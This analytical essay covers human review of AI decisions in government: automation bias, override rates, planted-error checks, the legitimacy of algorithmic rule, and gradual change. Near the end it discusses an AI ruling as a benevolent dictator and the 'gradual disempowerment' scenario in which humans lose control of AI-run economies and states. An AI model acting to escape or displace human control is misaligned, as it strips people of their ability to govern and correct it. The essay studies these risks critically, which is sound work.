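The size of the radiologists' lead depends on who settles the disagreements. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reported earlier conference results in which the AI was right in 23% of disagreements instead of 11%. Even in those results, more than three quarters of the overrides were right. A more important limit is that the specialists reviewed only the disagreements, so they would not have seen any case in which automation bias led a radiologist to accept a wrong AI result.

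Radiologists are not always more accurate than the AI. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, which covered 3,316 patients with suspected clots, the AI missed 23 clots and the radiologists' reports missed 60. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, found that the AI was right in about 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior doctors. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, by contrast, the tool differed from the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 scans, and the specialist who checked those scans agreed with the report in all but two. Human review was essential there, but the hospital could reasonably question whether the tool was useful. An agency can't assume from the Northwell figure that its own staff will do as well with a different tool.

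Reviewers' behaviour can also change after the first few months. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at another American health system as it introduced a clot-detecting tool. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same while each radiologist's monthly number of these scans nearly doubled. This is mildly reassuring, but death rates are too crude to reveal most missed clots.

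Other research gives some reason to worry about the second explanation. Spatola found that systems that give direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, and that people who had come to rely on them missed even obvious errors in their advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. A better AI therefore leaves reviewers fewer errors to find, and they may also catch a smaller share of them.

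A radiologist sees the same scan as the AI, an advantage many officials lack. A caseworker who sees only the AI's summary of a file has much less information for judging its recommendation. The Allegheny staff would also have had much less information if they hadn't taken the calls.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to have officials write down their own decision before the software shows its recommendation. Green considers this one of the more promising ideas, and some experiments have found that it reduces reliance on wrong advice.

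Reviewers who answer before seeing the AI's advice can still be misled by it. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells on 20 slides, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been right changed to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. The cadets and members of the public in the aircraft experiment also answered first, and some of them gave up a right answer.

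Judging first is still useful because it leaves a record of which decisions officials changed after seeing the AI's recommendation, and the agency can send some of those for a further check. But officials have to do all the work they would have done without AI. An agency could instead use the method on a random 500 of its 10,000 cases, which would take a twentieth of the work and still show what its staff would have decided without help. Those officials would need the original documents, because a judgment based on the AI's summary wouldn't be independent of the AI.

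### Planted errors and override rates

Reviewers who almost never see errors tend to miss more of them. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for a target object, such as a tool. People missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. Airports deal with this by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images of real bags. A benefits agency could add invented files containing known errors to the review queue, as long as it sent no letters about them.

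An agency could also use planted files to measure the catch rate, which is otherwise hard to know, but it would need a fair number of them. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 21% to 39%. In the worked example, that range includes both rates at which review is harmful and rates at which it just about does more good than harm. With 400 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to about 25% to 35%.

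Planting files that contain errors works only for errors that somebody at the agency can imagine. Robodebt's managers would not have planted a file with averaged income, because they treated averaging as correct.

Many agencies already have the data to calculate the override rate, the share of the AI's recommendations that reviewers reject. Green found guidance from European and British data-protection bodies that treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees too often. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is a bad sign, but two offices with the same rate can end up with very different numbers of errors. Suppose each office receives 10,000 recommendations, 500 of them wrong, and overrides 340, a rate of 3.4%. In one office, 150 overrides are right and 190 are wrong, which leaves 540 errors. In the other, 300 are right and 40 are wrong, which leaves 240.

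Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study of radiologists shows the same thing with real people. One group hovered over only 8% of the AI's alerts to see more, while another did so for 45%, yet both accepted 81% of the clots that the AI flagged. Those who hovered at rates in between accepted 91%. A manager could not have told from agreement rates alone which of the first two groups checked the alerts closely.

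A target for overrides would be worse than no target, because the easiest way to meet it is to overturn some recommendations at random, and most recommendations are right. The agency should instead have somebody reinvestigate a sample of overrides. If fewer than half were right, the review is adding errors. The agency should also have a sample of approvals reinvestigated, to find mistakes that both the AI and the reviewer made.

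### Time per case

Checking 10,000 recommendations takes 500 hours at three minutes each and 2,000 hours at twelve. An agency that bought AI to save staff time will be tempted to choose the shorter review. In the pathology experiment, time pressure seemed to make experts rely more heavily on the AI when it was wrong, though it did not make automation bias more frequent. Spatola argues that agencies should test whether staff can realistically scrutinise an output at the speed their jobs demand. A minimum time per case is easy to enforce, but reviewers can meet it by leaving a file open without reading it.

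Giving reviewers fewer files may work better. Suppose the AI can mark 1,000 of its 10,000 recommendations as doubtful, and those contain 300 of the 500 errors. Reviewers who still catch 30% of errors and overturn 2% of right answers would remove 90 errors and add 14, leaving 424 errors instead of 540. They would also have ten times as long for each file. If that raised their catch rate to 60%, 334 errors would remain.

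Reviewers may misinterpret a missing AI prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that hides predictions likely to be wrong and tells the user that it has done so. The 259 clinicians were right 66% of the time without AI, 56% when they saw a wrong prediction, and 64% when the system hid the wrong predictions. But with those predictions hidden, they also missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than they did without AI, perhaps because they took a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. An agency that uses this method should tell its staff that a file with a hidden prediction may contain an error in either direction, and check whether they act accordingly.

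### Making agencies prove that review works

All these remedies leave the reviewer responsible for a system that somebody else chose. Green's alternative, institutional oversight, shifts the burden to the agency. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, the agency would have to write a report explaining why the algorithm is suitable and giving evidence that the planned human review improves decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology after a public discussion.

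Some uses, such as police face recognition, Green would ban outright. For the rest, he asks how much the decision depends on discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People only |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

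Michigan's fraud findings belong in the top right of Green's scheme. Deciding whether someone lied takes judgment, and the software was wrong in most cases, so under the scheme Michigan would have kept it out of the decision instead of adding a reviewer. A simple calculation of tax from reliable records belongs in the bottom left, where Green accepts that too much human involvement could make decisions worse.

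Green wants developers to test people and an algorithm working together before an agency adopts the algorithm. They would test first with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and then with the officials who would use it. These trials could directly measure the two rates from the worked example. The West Point results are a reason to keep the second step, since a trial on the public alone would have overestimated how often cadets follow wrong advice.

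The weak point is that the agency produces the evidence about its own project. Australia's welfare department expanded Robodebt without properly evaluating its trials. A council may also approve a long technical report with little scrutiny, as officials may do with AI recommendations after reviewing many in a day. An outside body should therefore run the tests, or at least choose the cases, and publish the share of AI errors that reviewers caught and the share of their overrides that were right. It would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, because reviewers who improved the old model's recommendations may add errors to the new model's.

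## When is government with AI legitimate?

Suppose a benefits office makes 800 wrong decisions a year on its own and 500 with an AI system. If the office rejects the system, about 300 more people a year get a wrong decision, and they could fairly ask what they gained from that choice. Legitimacy is the quality that gives a government the right to rule. It is distinct from the ability to get results, but some philosophers think that results do much to create that right.

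In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to have competent people exercise political power over them competently. This principle supports the 300. Brennan was writing about voters and concluded that most countries should restrict the vote to people who know enough about politics, but the principle is easy to apply to software. If people have a right to competent government and AI is more competent, a government that refuses to use AI wrongs them.

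Fair procedures alone are not enough to make a government legitimate. Estlund points out in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that tossing a coin between two candidates is perfectly fair, because all citizens equally lack influence over the result. It also costs much less than an election. Yet hardly anyone would accept it, presumably because people expect citizens' views to lead to at least slightly better choices than chance.

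### "What makes you boss?"

David Estlund thinks the argument from results makes a mistake he calls the expert/boss fallacy. Knowing what the government should do doesn't by itself give someone the right to make everyone else do it. As Estlund puts it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government.

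Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give a more everyday example. If you are an excellent investor and your friend wastes money, you would make better choices about your friend's savings, but you still have no right to take them over.

Estlund thinks superior knowledge can help justify power, but only if every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones, could accept the claim to that knowledge. (Someone who thinks one race should rule the others doesn't count as reasonable.) Even if Catholics are right about God, atheists can reasonably doubt it, so Catholics may not rule on that ground. In a debate on Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund applied the same test to economists. Highly educated people might share a trait that distorts their moral judgment and that researchers haven't thought to control for. A citizen could reasonably worry about this even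 if the worry turned out to be mistaken.

The worry applies to AI, since a model may have picked up a bias in training that nobody has tested for. But AI can pass Estlund's test for some tasks. When a system checks whether two pay records are duplicates, anyone can verify a sample of its answers, and it is hard to see a reasonable basis for doubting a system that was right 9,990 times out of 10,000. However, checking a sample can't settle how much risk an elderly client should take to stay at home.

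Brennan concedes that restricting the vote seems to fail a test like Estlund's, but thinks that letting incompetent people rule is the greater injustice. With AI, a government can usually avoid that choice by using the more accurate system and letting elected people decide whether to use it and for what. The argument from results therefore supports using AI but does little to justify taking away anyone's final authority.

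### Governments already delegate to experts

The best defense of delegating decisions to AI is that voters don't elect food inspectors or central bankers either. If unelected experts may make binding decisions, it seems arbitrary to forbid an AI system from making them.

The history of such experts supports half of this reply. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) starts with America's railways. Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 because courts and legislatures could not work out what a reasonable freight rate was. The commission began to set future rates, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that Congress had not explicitly given it that power. The commission knew far more about rates than Congress did, which was a reason to delegate the power to it, but it did not have the power until Congress granted it through new laws in 1906 and 1910.

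Stone and Mittelstadt compare delegation to AI with insurance, where legislators set rules on capital and discrimination and let insurers calculate premiums. Legislators don't need to understand a model to decide who may use it and within what limits. This answers the common objection that voters know too little about AI to control it.

The reply fails when the people who make the important choices are outside the chain of delegation. The company Northpointe developed COMPAS, a risk score that American judges use when deciding whom to detain before trial. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, observes that Northpointe's chief executive could tell engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness and so affect decisions in dozens of places. Previously, nobody could do that without going through legislatures or courts. Stone and Mittelstadt think that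 a new relationship like this needs its own justification, even if the judge's power was already legitimate.

They consider three possible sources of that justification:

- **Consent** works only if people know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. A defendant can't choose another court. Poorer people also tend to have fewer alternatives, so they would more often live under systems that lack valid consent.
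- **Public reason**, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, requires reasons that no reasonable person would reject. Such reasons can support basic rights such as free speech. They can't tell a court how many harmless people it may detain to prevent one crime, because reasonable people disagree about that.
- **Democratic authorisation** gives everyone equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. It can settle a question even when the disagreement remains.

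Stone and Mittelstadt favour the last for high-stakes uses, and they accept that real democracies don't give everyone equal influence. In their view, a flawed democratic process confers some legitimacy, but a very unequal one may confer none. They also admit that democratic control doesn't guarantee fair results, since a council could vote openly for a cruel system.

Another difficulty is deciding who counts as "the people." In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) want tribal governments, tenant councils and other local bodies to be able to refuse a system, and individuals to be able to resist one that intrudes on their conscience. These rights would protect groups that a national majority ignores, but they would be hard to extend to every decision. For example, people could avoid a tax by refusing to have software calculate it.

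### Danaher's threat of algocracy

A legislature can authorise a system that nobody understands, but John Danaher, a legal philosopher, argued in 2016 that this lack of understanding itself threatens legitimacy. He calls a system an "algocracy" if algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within it. By that definition, even software that only informs an official can be algocratic.

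The argument in Danaher, *The Threat of Algocracy*, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on algocratic systems threatens legitimate decision-making.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. Software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so a book may sit beside a saucepan. Workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. Public decisions could also become difficult to follow as agencies build one system on top of another, some protected by trade secrets and others hard to interpret because they use machine learning.

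The first premise is easier to doubt. Few people understand the tax code, and fewer helped to write it. Danaher replies that this is a compromise we should escape if we can, and that AI may widen the gap between citizens and specialists. That is a fair reason to worry, but it doesn't show that today's tax offices are illegitimate, so the premise seems too strong. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* offers a narrower version, in which opacity undermines legitimacy only by leading a government to violate duties or rights. This seems closer to the truth. A city that can't explain how its software schedules the snowploughs has probably wronged nobody, but if it can't explain why it refused someone a benefit, that person can't contest the refusal.

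The argument still holds when a human signs off on the decision. An official who receives only a score can't understand the decision any better than the applicant can, and even well-informed reviewers often miss an AI's errors. Danaher adds that if a court or official does review the system, they will do so with the help of technical specialists, so rule by experts will replace rule by algorithm. This second worry is less serious, because governments already have experts who answer to an elected body, and a council can dismiss them.

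Explanations do more, but Danaher rightly rejects those that give only a system's purpose, such as telling a taxpayer that it "identifies likely evaders". People need to be able to examine and criticise the factors the system uses, though not every line of code. Andrew Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* goes further, arguing that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". That is equally true of a judge's ruling, but it shows why Danaher's first premise requires more than understanding. People must also be able to act on what they understand, for example by getting the decision reversed or the rule changed.

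### Who should get the explanation?

Seth Lazar thinks that governments owe explanations of their decisions primarily to the whole political community, because the community lets them govern. The more usual view is that they owe explanations to the person whom the decision affects.

Lazar asks what power is used for, how it is used, and who has the right to use it. Even with good aims, a government must follow known rules, treat like cases alike and answer for its mistakes, and it must have authority from the people it governs. Lazar also requires publicity, meaning that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether the government meets these standards.

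Lazar illustrates the reason for the requirement with a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies only them, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish and says she is a constable. She may be telling the truth, but neither you nor anyone nearby can know, so the town has failed to give her authority. Someone who receives an automated letter from a system that nobody can trace to a law is in much the same position.

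For an AI system, the explanation would cover the rules it applies, the data behind it, whether a trivial change to a file would reverse the result, and who made the design choices. It would include an audit trail from the decision back to a body that voters control. Most of this doesn't require interpreting a neural network. The government doesn't have to explain every decision in advance, as long as it can when somebody asks.

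One objection is that accuracy matters more than understanding how a system works. A sick person would choose a poorly understood drug over a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar answers that medicine has three advantages: trials can show that the drug works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. By contrast, a court that detains a defendant never learns what he would have done if released. Lazar's answer still allows some opaque systems in government, such as a well-tested tool for reading X-rays in a public hospital, which is probably right.

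An official can show which rule she applied, what evidence she had and who appointed her, and Lazar wants the same from software. Others object that human officials can't really explain themselves either, since people often invent reasons afterwards, but showing these things doesn't require perfect self-knowledge.

### Does existing law already cover AI?

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that American agencies can use machine learning within established legal principles. An algorithm needs a precisely stated objective, which helps to meet the "intelligible principle" requirement for delegating authority. Courts judge whether a procedure is fair by weighing what the person could lose, the risk of error and the cost of further safeguards, so greater accuracy counts in a system's favour. An agency can give reasons by disclosing what the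 system optimises and how well it did in tests. Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) says their work sets out conditions under which regulation "by robot" remains compatible with reason-giving and review.

Coglianese and Lehr's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks automated decisions are inherently unlawful, but they say themselves that legality is only one standard. Their view of reasons is also close to the one Danaher rejects, because a person who knows a system's goal and error rate still doesn't know why it refused her. And a legal duty helps only if somebody enforces it, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed by breaking existing law for four years.

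Two other legal scholars, Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, are more pessimistic. They argue that agencies received their powers because they were expert and efficient, so officials who don't understand their own software weaken the case for giving them power. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that expertise never gave agencies the right to govern. A weaker version of Calo and Citron's argument still holds, because if Congress delegated a decision to an agency for its staff's judgment, it may not have authorised the agency to pass that decision on to a software supplier.

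Caputo thinks existing law is part of the problem. Governments need expertise to handle complex technology, but expertise makes them harder to oversee. During a dispute about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts have relied on checking agencies' procedures, and those procedures have multiplied. A recent revision of the American limit for fine particles in the air took three years to change one number. It drew 700,000 comments, which would take one person working full time about six years to read at a minute each, and the agency wrote a 200-page preamble.

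Caputo's remedy is a "scrutable" state, one that outsiders can understand well enough to oversee. AI could translate technical records, point out the assumptions on which a conclusion depends, and let a court or a citizen question thousands of pages cheaply. American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact, so there is plenty to inspect. He proposes three legal changes:

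- A **Model and System Dossier** would record each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- A **material-model-change trigger** would identify updates that in effect amend the rule a system applies. The agency would then have to follow a formal process before making them.
- **Deference to audit** would have courts support agencies that had tested their AI to set standards, instead of deferring to their expertise.

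Danaher anticipated part of this proposal when he considered giving every citizen an AI assistant to make sense of the government's algorithms. He objected that citizens would depend on whoever built the assistants. He also noted that strong chess players who teamed up with computers did worse when they second-guessed the machine, so people in such partnerships may just learn to defer to it.

The chess comparison is too gloomy, because a citizen only has to find a fault that others can check, not outplay the government's system. An assistant that finds income averaging in a thousand pages of rules has done that. The dependence is still a problem, particularly if the agency, the court and the citizen all use the same company's model. Audits have a similar weakness, because someone has to choose the standards, and a system can pass an accuracy test while serving a goal that no legislature approved.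 Caputo accepts that being easy to inspect is only a precondition for accountability. The dossier and the trigger look useful even if the larger hopes for AI aren't met, since they mostly require agencies to write down what they are doing.

### One refused permit

In a hypothetical case, a café owner applies to put four tables on the pavement. The council's bylaw requires pavements to remain passable. A supplier's model scores each site for crowding from 0 to 100. The council refuses any site that scores above 65, and the café's site scores 68.

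| Question | An answer that fails | An answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the rule? | The supplier set the limit at 65 | The council, or an official it appointed, chose 65 after seeing its effects |
| What reasons does she get? | "Your score is above the limit" | The tables would leave 1.4 metres when the school next door lets out |
| Who can reverse it? | She can resubmit the form to the same model | An official can grant the permit, and the council can change the limit |

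Choosing the limit is a decision about what streets are for, though it may look like a technical setting. Suppose that of 400 applications a year, the city refuses 60 at a limit of 65 and would refuse 20 at a limit of 75. The choice between these limits decides whether 40 cafés get their tables. If an engineer at the supplier made that choice, the bylaw does little more than make the refusals look legal.

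A model update can later break the chain of authority. If the supplier retrains the model in March, a site that scored 62 in February might score 68 in April. The city would then be applying a different rule, even though neither the bylaw nor the street had changed. Caputo's trigger would make the city notice the change and perhaps consult people first.

Given the reason in the right-hand column, the owner can reply that the school closed in June. Her neighbours need other information, such as the refusal rates for each district, to judge whether the city treats similar cafés alike. The owner also needs an official who can look at a plan of the street and overrule the score. If there is no such official, she has no human recourse, even if the city's letter mentions an appeal.

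Whether a refusal passes the three tests is separate from whether it is the right decision. Even if her tables would have blocked the pavement, she would still have a complaint against a city that let its supplier make the rule, and so would people who have never wanted a table outside.

### What surveys of acceptance measure

Some people say they would welcome AI in government. In 2019, IE University in Spain asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions on running their country, and 25% were somewhat or totally in favour. In 2021, it asked people about giving some of the existing seats in their national parliament to an AI with access to their data. 51% of Europeans were in favour, including 66% in Spain, while 69% of people in Britain were against.

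These figures don't show that support doubled in two years, because the questions were different. An AI with some seats would share power with elected members, whereas "important decisions" could mean almost anything. Neither question specified who would choose the AI's goals or who could remove it. Some people may also have used the second question to express dislike of their politicians.

An experiment by Starke and Lünich (2020) comes closer to hybrid governance. They asked 572 people to rate decisions by EU politicians, by AI alone, and by politicians and AI together. Participants thought politicians alone left the most room for citizens to take part. They rated the mixed arrangement as highly as politicians alone for process and results, but tended to see AI alone as illegitimate. All three studies came before ChatGPT, so opinions may well have changed.

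Even a perfect survey would measure only whether people believe that a government has the right to rule. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call this belief "legitimacy," as does Abiri. It is useful to study because people who regard a decision as rightful are more likely to obey it. A well-behaved AI could cause a political crisis if the public saw no reason to accept its authority. Abiri recommends short letters giving reasons and a credible review of important decisions.

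But people can be wrong about who deserves their trust. Stone and Mittelstadt point to Enron and Volkswagen, which had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated decisions, because software looks objective, companies keep its workings secret, and people stop questioning a service they use every day. Many Australians paid Robodebt demands without disputing them, but that didn't make the debts lawful. A legitimate decision can also be unpopular, as when a properly elected council passes a fair parking rule that most drivers hate.

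### Can AI make an unelected government more legitimate?

The cabinet of the United Arab Emirates already has AI advisers, but the country does not choose its government through competitive national elections. Better advice could still spare residents a harmful policy, and a published record of the advice would make the government easier to criticise, at least where criticism is safe. In Lazar's terms, AI advisers can improve what the government does and how it does it, but they do not affect who has the right to govern.

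Stone and Mittelstadt use apartheid South Africa to separate these questions. The regime was plainly illegitimate, but it was right to enforce the law against murder, because preventing murder mattered more than the objection to its rule, though that objection remained. An unelected cabinet with an excellent AI adviser may likewise be justified in many of its decisions without gaining any right to make them. People who think legitimacy consists entirely of good results will disagree, but they would also have to accept that the skilled investor may take over the friend's savings. Engin and colleagues call the ability to govern without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency", and AI could greatly increase it.

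Lazar writes that you have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, just because he is a dictator. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, applies a similar thought to AI in *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory. He was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had suggested, with much uncertainty, that AI systems might one day hand out resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. Barak likens such an AI to a parent with human children and considers it rather close to a benevolent dictator.

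Barak expects AI to become far more intelligent than people but denies that this obliges anyone to accept its rule. He thinks no single party should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a safety-minded company or a well-behaved AI, and that a model's good character can't replace the democratic process. He argues that the United States did well for 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were all saints or geniuses. He also warns that governments have often used real dangers, such as Soviet spies and terrorists, to take away people's freedom.

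Spreading AI among many owners would help to prevent a dictatorship, but it wouldn't give any of them the right to govern. Ten companies could each run a city's permit system without a public vote. The essay also says little about how to limit the risks of making powerful AI widely available, though those risks are the main argument for keeping it in a few hands. Barak's case against the kindly ruler is stronger, and it holds even if the AI never makes a mistake. Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which people must be able to withdraw. Citizens who could no longer take power back from an AI would live under its rule whether or not they still agreed to it.

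## Is gradual change safer than revolution, and can it be reversed?

A government can try AI in one office and stop if it goes badly, which it cannot do with a revolution. This is the main reason to think hybrid governance is safer. But an office that has used AI for ten years may have lost the people who could do the work without it, which would make stopping much harder.

### The case for small steps

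The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic argument for gradual change in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He called reforming one institution at a time "piecemeal social engineering" and contrasted it with "utopian" engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint. Nobody knows enough to predict how a whole new society would work. If a government changes its courts, schools and farms in the same year and the harvest fails, it can't tell which change caused the failure. A government that introduces only unemployment insurance can see what happens to the unemployed and repair the scheme.

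Popper also argued on political grounds that a grand plan upsets many people's lives, so its leaders need great power to carry it out and have to ignore many complaints, including some from which they would have learned what was going wrong. AI would not solve this, because leaders could also ignore an AI summary of the complaints. Popper still accepted the use of force in a revolution against a tyranny if the aim was to create a democracy, by which he meant a system where citizens can remove their rulers without bloodshed.

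The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended small steps in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959). He argued that nobody can list all the goals of a policy, rank them and compare every option. In practice, officials compare a few options that differ slightly from what they already do, pick one, and expect to correct it later. In home care, for example, they can decide whether to give up twenty hours of housework for five more nurse's visits next month without deciding what a visit is worth in general. An optimising system can't work this way, because it needs that general value first.

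Officials who compare so few options will overlook things, and Lindblom relied on other people to notice. If the transport ministry forgets about noise, the health ministry or a residents' group will probably object. This protection weakens if they all ask the same AI model what matters.

Lindblom admitted that his method could miss excellent policies because no series of small steps leads to them. Yehezkel Dror, another policy scholar, added in 1964 that muddling through works only while present policies are mostly satisfactory and both the problems and the tools for solving them stay much the same. AI tools are changing too fast to meet that last condition, since the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every few months. An official who compares this year's plan with last year's may be comparing it with a plan for much weaker software.

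### What is a pilot worth?

A hypothetical reform has a 60% chance of working. It gains a city 100 if it works and loses it 200 if it fails. Adopting it at once is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 on average, so the city should not adopt it.

If the city first runs a pilot that costs 5 and reveals every failure, it adopts the reform only when the reform works, and the average value is 60 − 5 = 55. If the pilot reveals only half of the failures, the city still adopts a bad reform 20% of the time, and the average is 60 − 40 − 5 = 15. That average is still positive, whereas it would be negative without a pilot.

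| How the city introduces the reform | Average result |
|---|---|
| All at once | −20 |
| After a pilot that reveals every failure | 55 |
| After a pilot that reveals half of the failures | 15 |
| After a pilot that reveals a quarter of the failures | −5 |
| After a pilot that reveals every failure, but too late to avoid a quarter of the loss | 35 |
| After a pilot that reveals every failure, but too late to avoid any of the loss | −25 |

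In these figures, the outcome depends heavily on whether the pilot is informative and whether the city can undo it. In the last row, the city has paid 5 to learn about a disaster it can't escape. That could happen if it dismissed its experienced staff when the trial began.

AI pilots are often less informative than they look. Britain's housing-benefit risk score did better in its pilot than in three years of real use. A short trial also can't reveal slow failures. Caseworkers who learned the job without AI may supervise one well for a year, but that is poor evidence of how the office will perform once they have retired. Someone also has to act on the results, and Australia's welfare department failed to do so when its Robodebt trials went badly.

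Pilots also make people wait. If a pilot takes two of the ten years in which a reform would have helped, a working reform gains 80 instead of 100, and a perfect pilot is worth 43 instead of 55. That is still far better than −20, but the delay may seriously harm the people who wait. Pennsylvania's gradual abolition law of 1780 freed nobody who was already enslaved, and it made children born to enslaved mothers after it passed serve until they were 28.

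### Luxemburg against Bernstein

In the 1890s Germany's socialists argued about whether they still wanted a revolution. Eduard Bernstein, one of their leading writers, thought they should stop waiting for one. In *The Preconditions of Socialism* (1899), he argued that capitalism was not collapsing as Marx had expected, that the number of property owners was growing, and that workers were getting results from votes, trade unions and cooperatives.

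Rosa Luxemburg replied in *Social Reform or Revolution* (1899) that reforms leave power where it is. A union can win higher wages, but the employer still owns the factory and can take the raise back when the union is weak. She thought no law could end this relationship because no law had created it; workers took jobs because they owned no property to live on. She expected owners to abandon parliament if voters ever used it to threaten ownership. She supported the struggle for reforms, partly because it taught workers to organise, but held that anyone who chose reform instead of revolution had chosen a different goal.

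The pilot example can be adapted to their dispute. Let the present order be so bad that keeping it is worth −50. A perfect pilot then gives 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 − 5 = 35, which still beats acting at once, so a bad present is not enough to justify skipping the pilot. Luxemburg's objection is that the people who hold power also decide what to do with the result. If they block a share *b* of the reforms that work, the average falls to

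35 − 90*b*,

which is worse than −20 once *b* is above about 0.61. On these invented numbers, Luxemburg is right if incumbents would bury more than three in five successful reforms. The comparison is generous to her because it gives a revolution the same 60% chance as a reform.

In practice, incumbents did not block every reform. Western European countries introduced pensions, shorter working days and votes for everyone, mostly without abolishing private ownership. But fear of revolution seems to have helped. According to Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, all advanced economies built welfare states to stave off the threat of socialist revolutions that the industrial revolution had brought. German women got the vote in November 1918, just after the monarchy fell. Bernstein's gradual reform may have worked as well as it did because the revolution Luxemburg advocated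 was a credible alternative.

### Does AI strengthen the case for revolution?

Luxemburg's complaint is more convincing when incumbents control the AI, because they choose its objective. A government facing a rent strike could use a model to estimate the smallest concession that would end it. Bernstein's route to reform also depends on workers having something to withhold. Striking caseworkers can close a benefits office, but not if software does most of their work.

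AI weakens revolution too, so revolution isn't necessarily a better remedy. By 1906 Luxemburg had put her hopes in the mass strike, which only works if the economy needs the strikers. Revolutions have also often depended on soldiers refusing to shoot, as in Petrograd in February 1917, and automating the police might remove that check. If AI will make both votes and strikes less effective, it makes sense to settle who controls AI now, while both still work.

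Revolutions also have a poor record. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, 2011) covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, more than half of the countries were democracies, compared with fewer than one in ten after a successful violent campaign. Violence may not explain the whole difference, because violent campaigns may have faced harsher regimes from the start. Most of the campaigns did not try to replace a whole economic system, which is presumably harder.

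Luxemburg herself sharply criticized what followed the Russian Revolution. In 1918, she warned from prison that without elections, a free press and open debate, public life would die and a handful of leaders would rule through the bureaucracy. With AI, such leaders would need even fewer officials. They would also inherit the old government's databases and surveillance systems when no settled court or parliament could restrain them.

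The case for revolution is strongest where citizens have no peaceful way to change their rulers, which is roughly where Popper thought force could be justified. A democracy that can still vote to cancel an AI contract, and can carry out that decision, has a less destructive remedy.

### How small steps could add up

In a 1979 follow-up, Lindblom pointed out that a quick series of small steps can change a society more than an occasional big reform. This helps reformers who want fast change, but it also means that a government can make a large change without ever deciding to. If it delegates twenty tasks to AI, and each delegation has an independent 5% chance of becoming irreversible, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

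Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could gradually lose control as a whole, even if no AI rebels and each system does exactly what its owner asks. They think economies and states serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need people to work, pay taxes and follow orders, which limits how badly they can treat them. If AI removes that need, people will have only their deliberate influence left, and it will be harder to use.

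They believe the loss could be irreversible and might end in human extinction. Their paper argues from history and incentives and does not measure how far the process has gone, so it is best to consider its mechanisms separately.

Their account begins with competition because it explains why nobody would stop. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, so it must change or lose business. States compete too, especially in defence. Each might prefer that everyone kept more human control, but none wants to be the only one that does.

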